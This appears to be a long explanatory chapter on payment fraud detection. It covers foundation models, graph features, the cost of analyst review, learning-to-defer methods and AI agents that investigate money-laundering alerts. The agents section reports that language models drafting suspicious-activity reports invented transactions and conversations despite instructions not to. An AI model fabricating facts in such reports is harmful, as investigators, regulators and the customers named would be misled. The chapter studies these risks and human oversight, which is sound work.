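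### Thieves who test the defences

Thieves know within seconds whether a payment went through, while the company may wait two months for the dispute. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a fraud model at the payment company Ant International, describes one sequence of attempts. After a first payment was refused, someone tried a different card on the same device and network address. When that was also refused, the person changed both card and device but kept the address. This third attempt succeeded, 120 seconds after the first.

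In one group of payment histories, most of which showed such evasion, 96% of the adjustments after a refusal were made at the same merchant. The median wait was 4.8 minutes, compared with almost 23 hours for most of the other histories in the study. Some thieves are more patient and build up routine-looking activity on an account before they misuse it.

A hand-written rule is often the quickest answer to a new attack, because staff can deploy it at once. Sands recommends rules for this purpose but warns against keeping them for long, because the rules keep blocking honest customers who match them after the thieves have moved on.

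McKenzie exploited the thieves' dependence on quick answers. When he sold software online, a gang began testing cards in his shop, using email addresses that consisted of a fixed pattern, six random digits and hotmail.com. None of the roughly 8,000 copies he had sold had gone to such an address. He gave these buyers the software and showed the usual confirmation without charging their cards. The gang's list of working cards filled up with dead ones, and it soon left his shop alone. A classifier that can only accept or decline a payment could not have responded this way, although a programmer easily automated the trick once McKenzie had thought of it.

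The Coinbase data support half of Thiel's argument that software cannot keep up with such opponents. Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of payments that included 813 frauds, 206 of them from one coordinated attack in the eighth week. Their baseline, a conventional classifier made of many decision trees, missed much of the attack because it had learned from earlier fraud. Regular retraining raised recall on the attack by only 9 percentage points, since confirmed outcomes were always at least two weeks old.

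But the replacement that did much better was also automated. A language model that compared each payment with the same customer's recent activity raised recall on the attack by 38 points, with no labelled examples of it. On 55 frauds involving large sums, however, it did 16 points worse than the baseline until Tan and colleagues added rules drawn from its confirmed mistakes, which put it 11 points ahead. The full system took about 1.4 seconds per payment on average, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the classifier. Tan and colleagues intend it for risky or ambiguous payments already flagged by a faster system, which many companies give to analysts to review.

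### Evidence in the links between payments

The language model's success depended on seeing more than one payment. When Tan and colleagues showed it only the current payment, its recall over the whole nine weeks was 22 points below the conventional classifier's. When they also showed it the customer's recent history, its recall was 5 points above the classifier's. A transfer of an ordinary amount to a new recipient may be weak evidence of fraud by itself but strong evidence if it is the sixth such transfer in ten minutes.

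Connections between customers can matter just as much. Account K in the invented PayPal ring was found only through such a connection. A classifier that scores each payment separately will miss these connections unless engineers give it features that describe them, such as the number of accounts that have used one card.

Han and colleagues measured how much such connections add. Their model combines the past payments of the user, card and device with a table of facts about the current payment and a graph of links between users. They tested it on a sample of the company's past payments and had it flag the riskiest 0.5%.

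| Input | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|
| History, payment facts and graph | 10.1% |
| History and payment facts | 5.5% |
| Payment facts and graph | 1.8% |
| History only | 4.3% |
| Graph only | 0.7% |

Adding the graph nearly doubled the amount of fraud caught, but the graph was almost useless on its own. The results varied widely between runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, they support Levchin's belief in following money between accounts, and they show that software can now do some of this without drawing a picture for a person to examine.

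A fraud ring that spreads its payments over several banks is harder to catch because no bank sees the whole network of payments. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tests a way for institutions to share coded device fingerprints, which show that two accounts use the same device without exposing the customer's data. Sharing them raised recall on ring fraud by 6.7 percentage points. It does not remove the problem of late confirmation, which can limit the benefit of sharing confirmed cases. Even when confirmation took just one day, 78% of the rings' transactions took place before any institution had confirmed the ring. With a delay of seven days, the figure was 89%.

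### Automatic decisions today

Several organisations judge an ordinary online card payment, including the company that processes it for the merchant and the bank that issued the card. Each generally decides by computer, as McKenzie explains, and any of them can stop the payment. Stripe's system evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics in less than 100 milliseconds. Ant International allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process. No analyst can take part in a decision that fast, so people can only write the policy beforehand or review a payment that the system has held or already accepted.

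The biggest recent change is that models can learn from data without fraud labels. Engineers train a large model, called a foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Visa trained one called TREASURE on six billion card transactions by having it predict each cardholder's next transaction, and the financial company Revolut trained another on 24 billion events from 26 million customers, according to *CADENCE* (2026). The model first learns what normal customers do, and engineers then use the scarce confirmed frauds to adapt it.

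Han and colleagues show how much training a model first on unlabelled payments can reduce the need for labels. AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business in the Ant group, had only 732 confirmed frauds in its training data. When models could flag only 0.5% of payments, one with this prior training caught about 28% of fraud using a tenth of the labels. The same design without it caught 10% using all of them.

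The best-known results come from Stripe, which announced its payments foundation model in May 2025 after training it on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe said that detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses had risen by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports what appears to be the same result as a rise from 59% to 97%. The improvement is large, but card testing produces bursts of similar small payments, which may be easier to recognise than a single expensive purchase with a stolen card. Neither figure measures how many legitimate payments the model blocked.

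Unlike a change of threshold, better information can reduce both missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* reports in 2026 that models adapted to individual merchants find at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. Sands describes how merchants used to block every payment with a wrong security code, even when an honest customer had mistyped it. Stripe now lets them accept such a payment if its other signals look safe, which raised the share of successful payments by 1.3 percentage points without increasing fraud.

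Visa also reported gains in *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025), where the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems in use. All of these figures are companies' measurements of their own products, and most are relative improvements over a baseline that outsiders cannot inspect.

Ant International's 2026 trial is more informative because the company assigned live payments to three models at random. In the first eight weeks, the models scored card payments without intervening, so the company could see how all of the payments turned out. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for an older model that engineers refitted regularly and 16.5% for a more recent one. In the next ten weeks, each model made real decisions under the same limit. The new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the older model's,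 or 26% lower after adjusting for differences in payment dates.

Han and colleagues' headline figure is a 37.9% reduction in the overall loss rate, pooled across several of the company's payment businesses. The 26% figure is more cautious, but it may also change, because the company counted outcomes only until 25 October, 11 days after the trial ended, and more disputes will have come in since. Because assignment was random, these late disputes should affect all three models in much the same way.

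The trial also shows how much the rarity of fraud still matters. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, as at Stripe, a million payments contain 1,000 frauds. A model that flags the top 0.5% and catches 29.8% of fraud flags 5,000 payments, of which 298 (about 6%) are fraudulent, and misses about seven frauds in ten. This is four times as good as the older model but would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The trial compared only models, so it cannot show whether analysts would have improved on the best one.

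National figures cover more than one company, but they measure all defences together. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million. In the European Economic Area, the EBA and ECB found that the value of card fraud grew by 4% in 2024, while its share of all card spending stayed roughly level.

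Better classifiers probably deserve some of the credit, but so does strong customer authentication, the European requirement for a second proof of identity, such as confirmation in a banking app. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the area, where this requirement may not apply, than for domestic payments. As at PayPal, making theft harder can reduce fraud as much as detecting it.

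### Fake identities and willing customers

The difficulty of handling links between payments has eased more than the other original obstacles, at least within one company's network. Prior training makes up for some missing labels, but companies still have to wait for disputes or pay for experiments. Precision remains low because fraud is rare, and somebody still has to choose *C* and *L*. Meanwhile, fraudsters have gained new tools.

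Bakouch writes that fraudsters use generative AI to produce identities, documents and websites convincing enough to pass many platforms' checks. A newly invented person has no payment history, the input that helped Ant's model most. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, describe the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) in applications for new accounts. They also say that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Both companies stand to benefit from concern about fraud, and they attribute the rise to more manipulation of customers without measuring how much of it involved AI.

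Stripe now offers a check that examines a merchant's website for signs a human analyst would look for, such as luxury goods at absurd prices, a misspelled brand name in the web address, or AI-written text. A platform can act on the result automatically or send the merchant to manual review.

Honest behaviour is changing too, as customers begin to let AI agents shop for them. An automated purchase is therefore no longer a clear warning sign. Stripe scores payments on how likely they are to have been made by a malicious bot rather than a customer's own agent. Any model trained on data from when nearly all honest shoppers were human will need new examples of both malicious bots and customers' agents.

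The most stubborn problem is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the real customer to send money, perhaps for an investment that does not exist. The victim uses the usual device and password and passes the identity check. British losses to this fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, including a record £221.5 million lost to investment fraud, up 40%. Across the European Economic Area, manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. The EBA (2025) says that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, but that manipulation will need new measures.

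Existing defences are working against some of these scams. UK Finance reports record low losses to criminals who pose as a company's chief executive or send false invoices, and credits the banks' investment in prevention and customer education. But purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. The decisive evidence in these scams is often in a conversation that the bank cannot see. Of all authorised fraud cases, 66% begin online and another 17% over telephone networks. British banks have started to receive live warning signals from mobile networks, which makes a little of that evidence available to classifiers.

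Liability also affects how hard a bank tries to stop such payments. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Suppose delaying an honest transfer costs a bank €10 and a scam takes €1,000. If the bank counts the whole loss, it should delay a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If it counts only its own 15%, the threshold rises to 10/160, or about 6%, and the bank lets more scams through with the same classifier.

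The United Kingdom has shifted more of the loss to payment firms, which reimbursed 88% of the money covered by its new rules in the first year. The payments regulator, the PSR (2026), reported that customers made about 438,300 claims between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 301,500 were covered by the rules. These claims also give banks more confirmed cases to learn from, but only after victims realise what has happened.

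Sometimes bank staff can see evidence that a classifier lacks. In April 2025, two customers came into a British bank branch to withdraw or send £15,000 for work on their gutters, having already paid the roofers £16,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. The training scheme that led to the call prevented £58.8 million of theft in 2025, equal to about a tenth of what British customers lost to authorised fraud that year.

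## How cases are ranked and divided between machine and analyst

Most fraud analysts see only the cases that software sends them, so what they catch depends on how the software selects them. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week for signs that a customer is a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to move stolen funds. Three analysts can investigate about 100 of these cases. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank gets from its raw records to the analysts' verdicts.

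### From scattered records to a ranked list

The software first has to join records that refer to the same person or account. Suppose a bank has a current account for "Jan Kowalski" and a savings account for "J. Kowalsky", with the same date of birth and telephone number. If the software treats them as two people, money that comes in through one account and leaves through the other looks like two unrelated payments. If it wrongly joins two people, a stranger's suspicious history appears on an honest customer's record. *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) describes a regional bank that merged its customer profiles, transactions and outside data after a single case exposed how fragmented its systems were.

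OCBC combines transactions, application records, device data and watchlists, and calculates 280 features for each customer. Some compare the last seven days with the last 180 to detect bursts of activity. Others count links to customers the bank has already reported as suspicious. A model made of many small decision trees turns the features into a score, and a second step adjusts the score so that it can be read as a probability. Adjusted scores above 0.8 were off by about two percentage points on average.

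An analyst can't tell from a score alone where to look. OCBC's analysts first received charts showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, but found them slow to read. A language model now turns the ten largest contributions into a short written explanation, for example that incoming money has suddenly risen well above the account's usual level.

Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 alerts. The one they chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three commonly exaggerated a feature's contribution, occasionally tenfold. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test could not show whether a fluent explanation makes an innocent customer look guilty. Even an accurate explanation only accounts for the score, and a feature that raises the score need not be evidence of a crime. At OCBC, the most influential feature was the customer's age, with older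 people scoring higher.

After the review, the bank records the analyst's verdict and retrains the model on these verdicts and on police orders to seize funds. This brings back the selective labels problem, since a mule with a low score never gets a review. OCBC also adds uninvestigated customers to its training data as examples of honest behaviour, though some of them may be mules.

### Reading only the top of the list

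If analysts can read only *k* cases, the most useful measure of a ranking is its precision among the top *k*, because the order of the cases below that doesn't affect their work. In the invented batch of 1,000 payments from the start, this precision is 80% for *k* = 10 and 30% for *k* = 50. The 40 extra reviews found seven more frauds, a success rate of 17.5%, which is the figure a manager should consider when deciding whether to hire another analyst.

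Simple rules often don't rank alerts well enough for analysts to know which to review first. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates the staff needed for a hypothetical volume of payments, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six working hours per analyst per day. A trained model would raise about 255 alerts a day, which would need 12 to 14 analysts. A set of rules would raise about 533,000, which by the same arithmetic would need almost 30,000. A team using those rules would have to pick alerts more or less arbitrarily.

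At OCBC, analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. The result covers one month of live use, and the two percentages describe different sets of alerts. The analysts had also read the model's explanations before giving the verdicts used as ground truth.

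### Checking the cases nobody flagged

A bank can have high precision at the top of the ranking and still miss many mules. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 81.6%, but they calculated it only from cases that analysts had reviewed, so mules whom nobody investigated were not counted as missed.

A random sample of unflagged cases can fill this gap. Suppose the model scores 25,000 cases in a week and analysts find 89 mules among the top 100. They then investigate a random 500 of the other 24,900 and find two mules. That suggests about 100 mules among the unflagged cases, so recall would be 89 out of 189, or 47%. Because the sample contained only two mules, this estimate is very uncertain. With 95% confidence, the number of missed mules could be from about 12 to 360, and recall from about 20% to 88%. Investigating the sample would also take OCBC's team five weeks of full-time work.

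In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) uses random audits to decide which cases a company may automate. The company sets one limit for the share of frauds among automatic approvals and another for the share of honest payments among automatic blocks. Analysts keep deciding the cases in a band of scores until the audits show that the band meets its limit.

Audits go out of date, because the outcomes of recent cases are still unknown. Deng proves that past data alone cannot put a limit on the current risk. The proof imagines two worlds that match everything the company has observed so far. In one, all of its recent automatic decisions are right, and in the other, all of them are wrong. No test of the existing data can tell the two worlds apart. The company therefore has to assume a maximum rate at which the risk can rise, and it may automate a band only if

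(highest risk consistent with the audits) + (assumed rise per week) × (average age of the audits in weeks) ≤ limit.

In a simple version of this test, a company that wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of its automatic approvals are fraudulent needs about 300 audits that find no fraud. If the audits are five weeks old on average and the risk might rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, the company must use a limit of 0.5% for the audited approvals, which takes about 600 audits that find no fraud. Deng's own test is stricter because it covers many thresholds and periods at once.

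Deng simulated these audits on two sets of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions, assuming that the risk did not change. The method automated 67% to 84% of cases. On the Bitcoin data it automated 81%, but people still had to review 43% of all cases, more than half of them for audits. Too many audits use up the time that automation was supposed to save, but with too few the company waits longer before it can automate anything.

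### What a review is worth

A review is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of mistakes by more than the review costs. As before, *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from accepting a fraud and *C* the cost of blocking an honest payment. The best automatic decision therefore has an expected cost of *pL* or (1 − *p*)*C*, whichever is smaller.

An analyst makes mistakes too. Let *a* be the share of frauds that the analyst accepts, *b* the share of honest payments that the analyst blocks, and *r* the cost of the review. The value of a review is the expected cost of the best automatic decision, minus the expected cost of the analyst's mistakes, minus the cost of the review:

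*V* = min{*pL*, (1 − *p*)*C*} − [*apL* + *b*(1 − *p*)*C*] − *r*.

Suppose that a fraud costs $500, a wrongful block costs $50 and a review costs $5, and that the analyst gets 10% of frauds and 10% of honest payments wrong. If the probability of fraud is 0.10, accepting the payment costs $50 on average and blocking it costs $45. Sending it to the analyst costs $14.50 on average, made up of $5 for the review, $5 for missed frauds and $4.50 for wrongful blocks. The review therefore saves $30.50 compared with blocking, the cheaper of the other two options.

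| Probability of fraud | Cost of accepting | Cost of blocking | Cost of analyst's mistakes | Value of review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $10.00 | $49.00 | $5.90 | −$0.90 | Machine accepts |
| 0.10 | $50.00 | $45.00 | $9.50 | $30.50 | Analyst |
| 0.30 | $150.00 | $35.00 | $18.50 | $11.50 | Analyst |
| 0.95 | $475.00 | $2.50 | $47.75 | −$50.25 | Machine blocks |

Reviews pay for themselves when the probability of fraud is between about 2.2% and 42%. They are worth most at 9.1%, where accepting and blocking cost the same. At 2%, a review prevents $4.10 of expected losses but costs $5. At 95%, the machine's block is almost always right, while the analyst would let a tenth of the frauds through. The cases sent to analysts should therefore be centred well below 50%, the point at which one might expect the model to be least sure.

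The width of this band depends heavily on the analyst's skill. An analyst who never made a mistake would be worth consulting at probabilities between 1% and 90%. For an analyst who errs 20% of the time in each direction, the band shrinks to between 3.7% and 25%.

The loss at 0.95 is large because the company treats the analyst's verdict as final. Even after an analyst with these error rates clears such a payment, the probability of fraud is about 68%, so the company would do better to block it anyway and lose only the $5. Real error rates also vary between cases. An analyst who has just spoken to the cardholder may be far more reliable than one who has only looked at the score.

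The formula also changes if the machine isn't allowed to block anyone. At OCBC, an analyst has to review every flagged customer before the bank acts, so the only automatic option is to leave the account alone. With the numbers above, reviewing a case with a score of 0.95 would then be worth about $422, and analysts should start with the highest scores. Stripe's default settings block the payments with the highest scores, so its review queue covers the band below them.

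A bank switching from OCBC's design to Stripe's would need reliable probabilities for the middle scores. OCBC has hardly any confirmed outcomes there, with at most eight customers in each group of scores below 0.8. OCBC would have to review more of these customers before switching.

When more cases are worth reviewing than the staff have time for, the team should take those with the highest *V*, which has the same effect as raising *r* until the staff can handle the queue. At $20 a review, the band in the example narrows to 5.5–26%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise lets the cost of consulting an expert depend on how busy the experts are. In the Pix simulator, a fixed rule that could block payments did better than a rule that took the queue into account. That advantage disappeared when Zeimarani and colleagues halved the number of analysts, so a policy that works well at one staffing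 level may not suit another.

### From low confidence to learning to defer

The oldest method of deferral considers only how confident the machine is. Under a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, a classifier decides the cases it is sure about and rejects the others, which here means passing them to a person. If every mistake costs 1 and every rejection costs *d*, the classifier should reject a case when

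max{*p*, 1 − *p*} < 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, people review every case with a probability between 10% and 90%. The value-of-review formula gives the same rule when both kinds of mistake are equally serious and the reviewer is never wrong.

Reviewers are sometimes wrong, often on the same cases as the machine. A blurred passport photograph may be as hard for a person to judge as for a classifier, and sending it to an analyst then costs money without improving the decision. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel criticised the older approach for ignoring how well the person performs. They proposed learning to defer, which also estimates from past decisions how likely a person is to get each case right.

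The version for a team uses two functions. A classifier *h* gives the machine's answer for a case *x*, and a rejector *r* chooses who decides, with *r*(*x*) = 0 for the machine and *r*(*x*) = *j* for analyst *j*. If *y* is the true answer and *m*ⱼ the answer of analyst *j*, training tries to minimise the probability that whoever decides is wrong:

P(*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + Σⱼ P(*r*(*x*) = *j* and *m*ⱼ(*x*) ≠ *y*).

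The best rule gives each case to the machine or analyst most likely to be right about it. If the machine has a 70% chance of being right about an application and the best analyst has a 65% chance, the machine should decide it, whereas Chow's rule with *d* = 0.1 would send it to an analyst.

Some methods train both functions together, so the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, warn against this in practice because if several analysts are ill one day, the classifier has to decide cases it did not learn to handle. Most methods for teams also require training data in which every analyst has judged every case, but companies usually pay only one analyst to look at each alert.

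### Matching cases to analysts

Alves and colleagues propose DeCCaF, a method that needs only one analyst's verdict per case. It uses one model to classify cases, a second to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right, and a program to assign the cases. The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from mistakes that analysts share. Training gives more weight to cases where a mistake costs more.

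The assignment program considers a whole batch of cases at once, with a limit on how many each analyst can take. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each have time for one case:

| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

A program that goes through the list in order gives case 1 to Ana, who is the better judge of it, and leaves case 2 to Ben. On average, they get 1.55 of the two cases right. If Ben takes case 1 and Ana takes case 2, the average rises to 1.80.

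Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model raised the alerts, and then nine synthetic analysts and a classifier each decided about a tenth of them. The six scenarios combined two alert volumes with three ratios between the costs of the two kinds of mistake. On average, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4%.

That figure appears to be relative to other methods of deferral. Compared with the classifier alone, the reduction was 18% to 31%. The table gives results for the middle cost ratio, where wrongly refusing an applicant counts as 0.057 of a missed fraud. Its columns show the total cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, in missed frauds.

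| Who decides the alerts | Alerts on 5% of honest applicants | Alerts on 15% of honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: refuse every flagged applicant | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Rival deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

About half of the improvement over the classifier in the first column came from adding analysts and assigning cases at random. The rest came from choosing the right analyst for each case. In one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The costs exclude the analysts' wages. The experiment fixed the number of alerts sent to people, so it tests who should review an alert but cannot show how many alerts deserve a review.

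Alves and colleagues found less benefit from matching in FiFAR, their earlier dataset of bank account applications. It contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts, along with 300 test scenarios that differ in batch size, the share of cases sent to people, the number of absent analysts and the make-up of the team. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, some rely on only a few features, and some are especially likely to refuse older applicants.

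With mixed teams, the best method was simply to refuse applicants with the top 5% of scores, assign the next band to analysts at random and accept everyone else. This reduced the weighted cost of mistakes from 918 for the model alone to about 755. Two methods based on predicting each analyst's mistakes reduced it only to about 765 to 790, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds. They usually did better than random assignment when the whole team consisted of analysts who relied on few features or were biased against older applicants, because mistakes of that kind are easier to predict.

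Raising the share of cases that people could review from 20% to 50% improved the simple method by less than 1%. It also put older applicants at a slightly greater disadvantage than the model alone had, and the model was already about three times as likely to wrongly refuse them as younger applicants.

Both studies simulate their analysts with formulas. For each decision, the program takes the true answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application's features and, for some analysts, on the model's score. This assumes that people know something the classifier does not, which is one of the main things a real trial would need to establish. For DeCCaF, Alves and colleagues also set the analysts' error rates so that the average decision cost less than refusing every flagged applicant. In the first column of the table, the classifier alone did hardly better than refusing them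 all, so the analysts' advantage over it came largely from how the error rates were set.

No one has yet shown that real analysts' mistakes follow patterns a model can learn from a few thousand decisions, or that those patterns last. People get tired and learn on the job. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with workload, but its people are simulated too. Analysts may also behave differently once they know the software sends them only hard cases. The most skilled analysts might appear to perform worst because they get the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some cases at random, which would allow a fair comparison and provide better training data. They say a company would need decisions from its own staff before using such a system.

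### AI agents that investigate alerts

Deferral methods determine who gets a case. Since 2025, banks and researchers have also used AI agents to do part of the work on a case after it has been assigned. In an agent, a language model chooses a step, such as a database query, and uses the result to choose the next one.

*AMLBench* (2026) is a test based on real cases of cryptocurrency laundering, in which an agent starts with some clues and a period to investigate. In each round, the model picks one or more queries, and the software adds the transactions they return to the case history. This continues until the model submits a list of findings in a fixed format. An analyst using PayPal's graph display did much the same, except that the analyst, not the model, chose what to trace next.

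Other systems leave that choice with the analyst. A prototype in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) uses a database of customers and their connections to answer questions in ordinary language. The model is instructed to take facts only from the database and to point out missing information. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes software that recommends what to do with an alert, cites its evidence and identifies which missing information would change the recommendation. An investigator can check such a recommendation more easily than a score alone.

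The banks' own evidence mostly concerns speed. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In trials run by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, generative AI cut the time to prepare a suspicious transaction report by 30% to 80% (The Standard, *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*).

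A global bank in Hong Kong reports that investigations became about 50% faster, false positives fell by 60%, and it detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. Rowena attributes these results to a new platform that scores risk across more than a billion transactions a month. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better ranking, with no agent involved.

Faster research makes reviews cheaper, so more cases are worth reviewing. If the review in the earlier example cost $2.50 instead of $5, the band of scores sent to analysts would widen from 2.2–42% to 1.6–45%. The change at the lower end could add a lot of work because most payments have low scores. The upper end moves little because the analyst's mistakes matter more there than the cost of the review.

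Agents also draft reports. A bank in the United States generally has 30 days after it detects suspicious activity to file a report with the authorities. The government estimates that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave the raw case data to general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The drafts were adequate for simple cases, but in complex ones the models invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved.

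Their own system divides the work among several agents. One identifies the likely type of crime, and others examine payments, locations and messages or search news and sanctions lists. Another agent writes the draft, and a further agent checks it against the data before an investigator edits it. Six investigators at a financial technology company gave the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency.

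Naik and colleagues present the second rating as a time saving of about 61%, which is 3.06 divided by 5. By this calculation, even the lowest possible rating of 1 would count as a 20% saving. They did not report timing anyone, so the result shows only that investigators found the drafts moderately helpful.

Some systems go further and close routine alerts automatically. The regulator's report from HKMA (2024) describes banks where AI monitoring replaces the initial assessments that staff used to do by hand. Vendors now offer agents that do this too. SymphonyAI describes software that closes low-risk alerts with written reasons before an analyst sees them, and says that a conventional review often takes 30 to 90 minutes. FinTech Global's *AI agent speeds up fraud alert reviews* (2026) describes a product that automates clear-cut cases and passes ambiguous ones to people. The results from FNBO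 and the Hong Kong banks cover faster work and better detection, but not how often an automatically closed alert involved a real crime.

### Which decisions stay with people

At OCBC, trained analysts decide whether to act against a customer, and the bank does not accept the language model's explanation as sufficient grounds. Investigators who use Co-Investigator AI finish the report themselves. In *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), the HKMA holds boards and senior managers responsible wherever AI influences a decision, and expects them to be able to explain how the models work and how the bank checks them. Few Hong Kong banks let AI agents act autonomously in their core detection systems, and the HKMA expects agents to work under investigators' supervision for now.

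Rules elsewhere are still being developed. According to the software company 360factors, American banking regulators excluded generative AI and agents from their guidance on model risk in April 2026, although its general principles still apply. Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* quotes a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, about agents that act without human validation and approval.

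These arrangements mostly protect customers from automatic accusations, and do less to protect the victims of crimes that the software misses. An agent that closes 900 of every 1,000 alerts makes the final decision on those 900, even if a person signs every report the bank files. Deng's test for automatic approvals applies here too, and checking that no more than 1% of the closed alerts are real crimes would again take about 300 random reviews. If the bank repeated that check for every 1,000 alerts, it would lose a third of the work it had saved. A large bank could spread the same 300 reviews over many more alerts, provided the criminals' methods did not change in the meantime.

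In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed 12 practices for the responsible use of AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board's recommendations on human oversight reflect how little people can review at scale and point banks towards using AI to monitor other AI systems.

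## What reviewers add and how review fails

Most of the systems described so far end with a person confirming or overruling the software's output. This step improves the decision only if the person has information the software lacks or notices when the software is wrong. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that good compliance work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. Recent trials suggest that people are often bad at this, even after training, but that better review design can help.

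### What a person can find out

An analyst who phones the customer can get evidence that the score doesn't include, while rereading the record behind the score provides nothing comparable. Suppose a payment has a 30% probability of fraud, and the bank expects 95% of honest customers to confirm their payments when it calls. In 20% of card thefts, the thief has also taken over the victim's phone number and confirms the payment. In the rest, the victim answers and denies it. A confirmation then lowers the probability of fraud to 8%, and a denial raises it to 87%.

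The call helps much less when a criminal has persuaded the real customer to pay. If 80% of these victims confirm the payment, a confirmed payment still has a 27% probability of fraud, so the caller has to ask who suggested the payment and what they promised. Zeimarani and colleagues assume a similar difference in their Pix simulator, where analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent payments they review after an account takeover but only 55% of those in which a criminal has manipulated the customer. These rates are a plausible guess, because no one has measured them on Pix.

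People can also recognise a scheme that is missing from the training data, as McKenzie did in his shop. They can form a hypothesis that connects separate cases, as the analyst did with the invented PayPal ring.

Finally, a reviewer can give a reason that the bank can defend later. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that recorded alerts and review decisions may become important in lawsuits over the exploitation of older customers, where the parties dispute what a bank knew before it released a payment. If a reviewer dismissed an alert without recording a reason, the bank could find that decision hard to defend.

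Language-model agents can now do a good deal of this work. The model tested at Coinbase caught much of a new attack without labelled examples. Agents can also search linked accounts, draft a reasoned report and, if a bank gives them the tools, contact customers. They cannot use evidence that nobody has recorded, such as the roofers' van outside the bank branch. A written reason is worthless if the model has invented the facts in it. A court or regulator will still want a person or company to answer for the decision.

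People who know the subject can catch many of these inventions. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually noticed the inventions, and working with it led to fewer errors overall. They often described the inventions as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% is based on what the cardiologists reported, so it excludes any inventions they overlooked.

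### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Some studies measure reliance on the machine by how often people agree with it, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does for parole decisions. Agreement alone can be misleading. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 90 times, but so does a reviewer who accepts all ten errors and rejects ten correct answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

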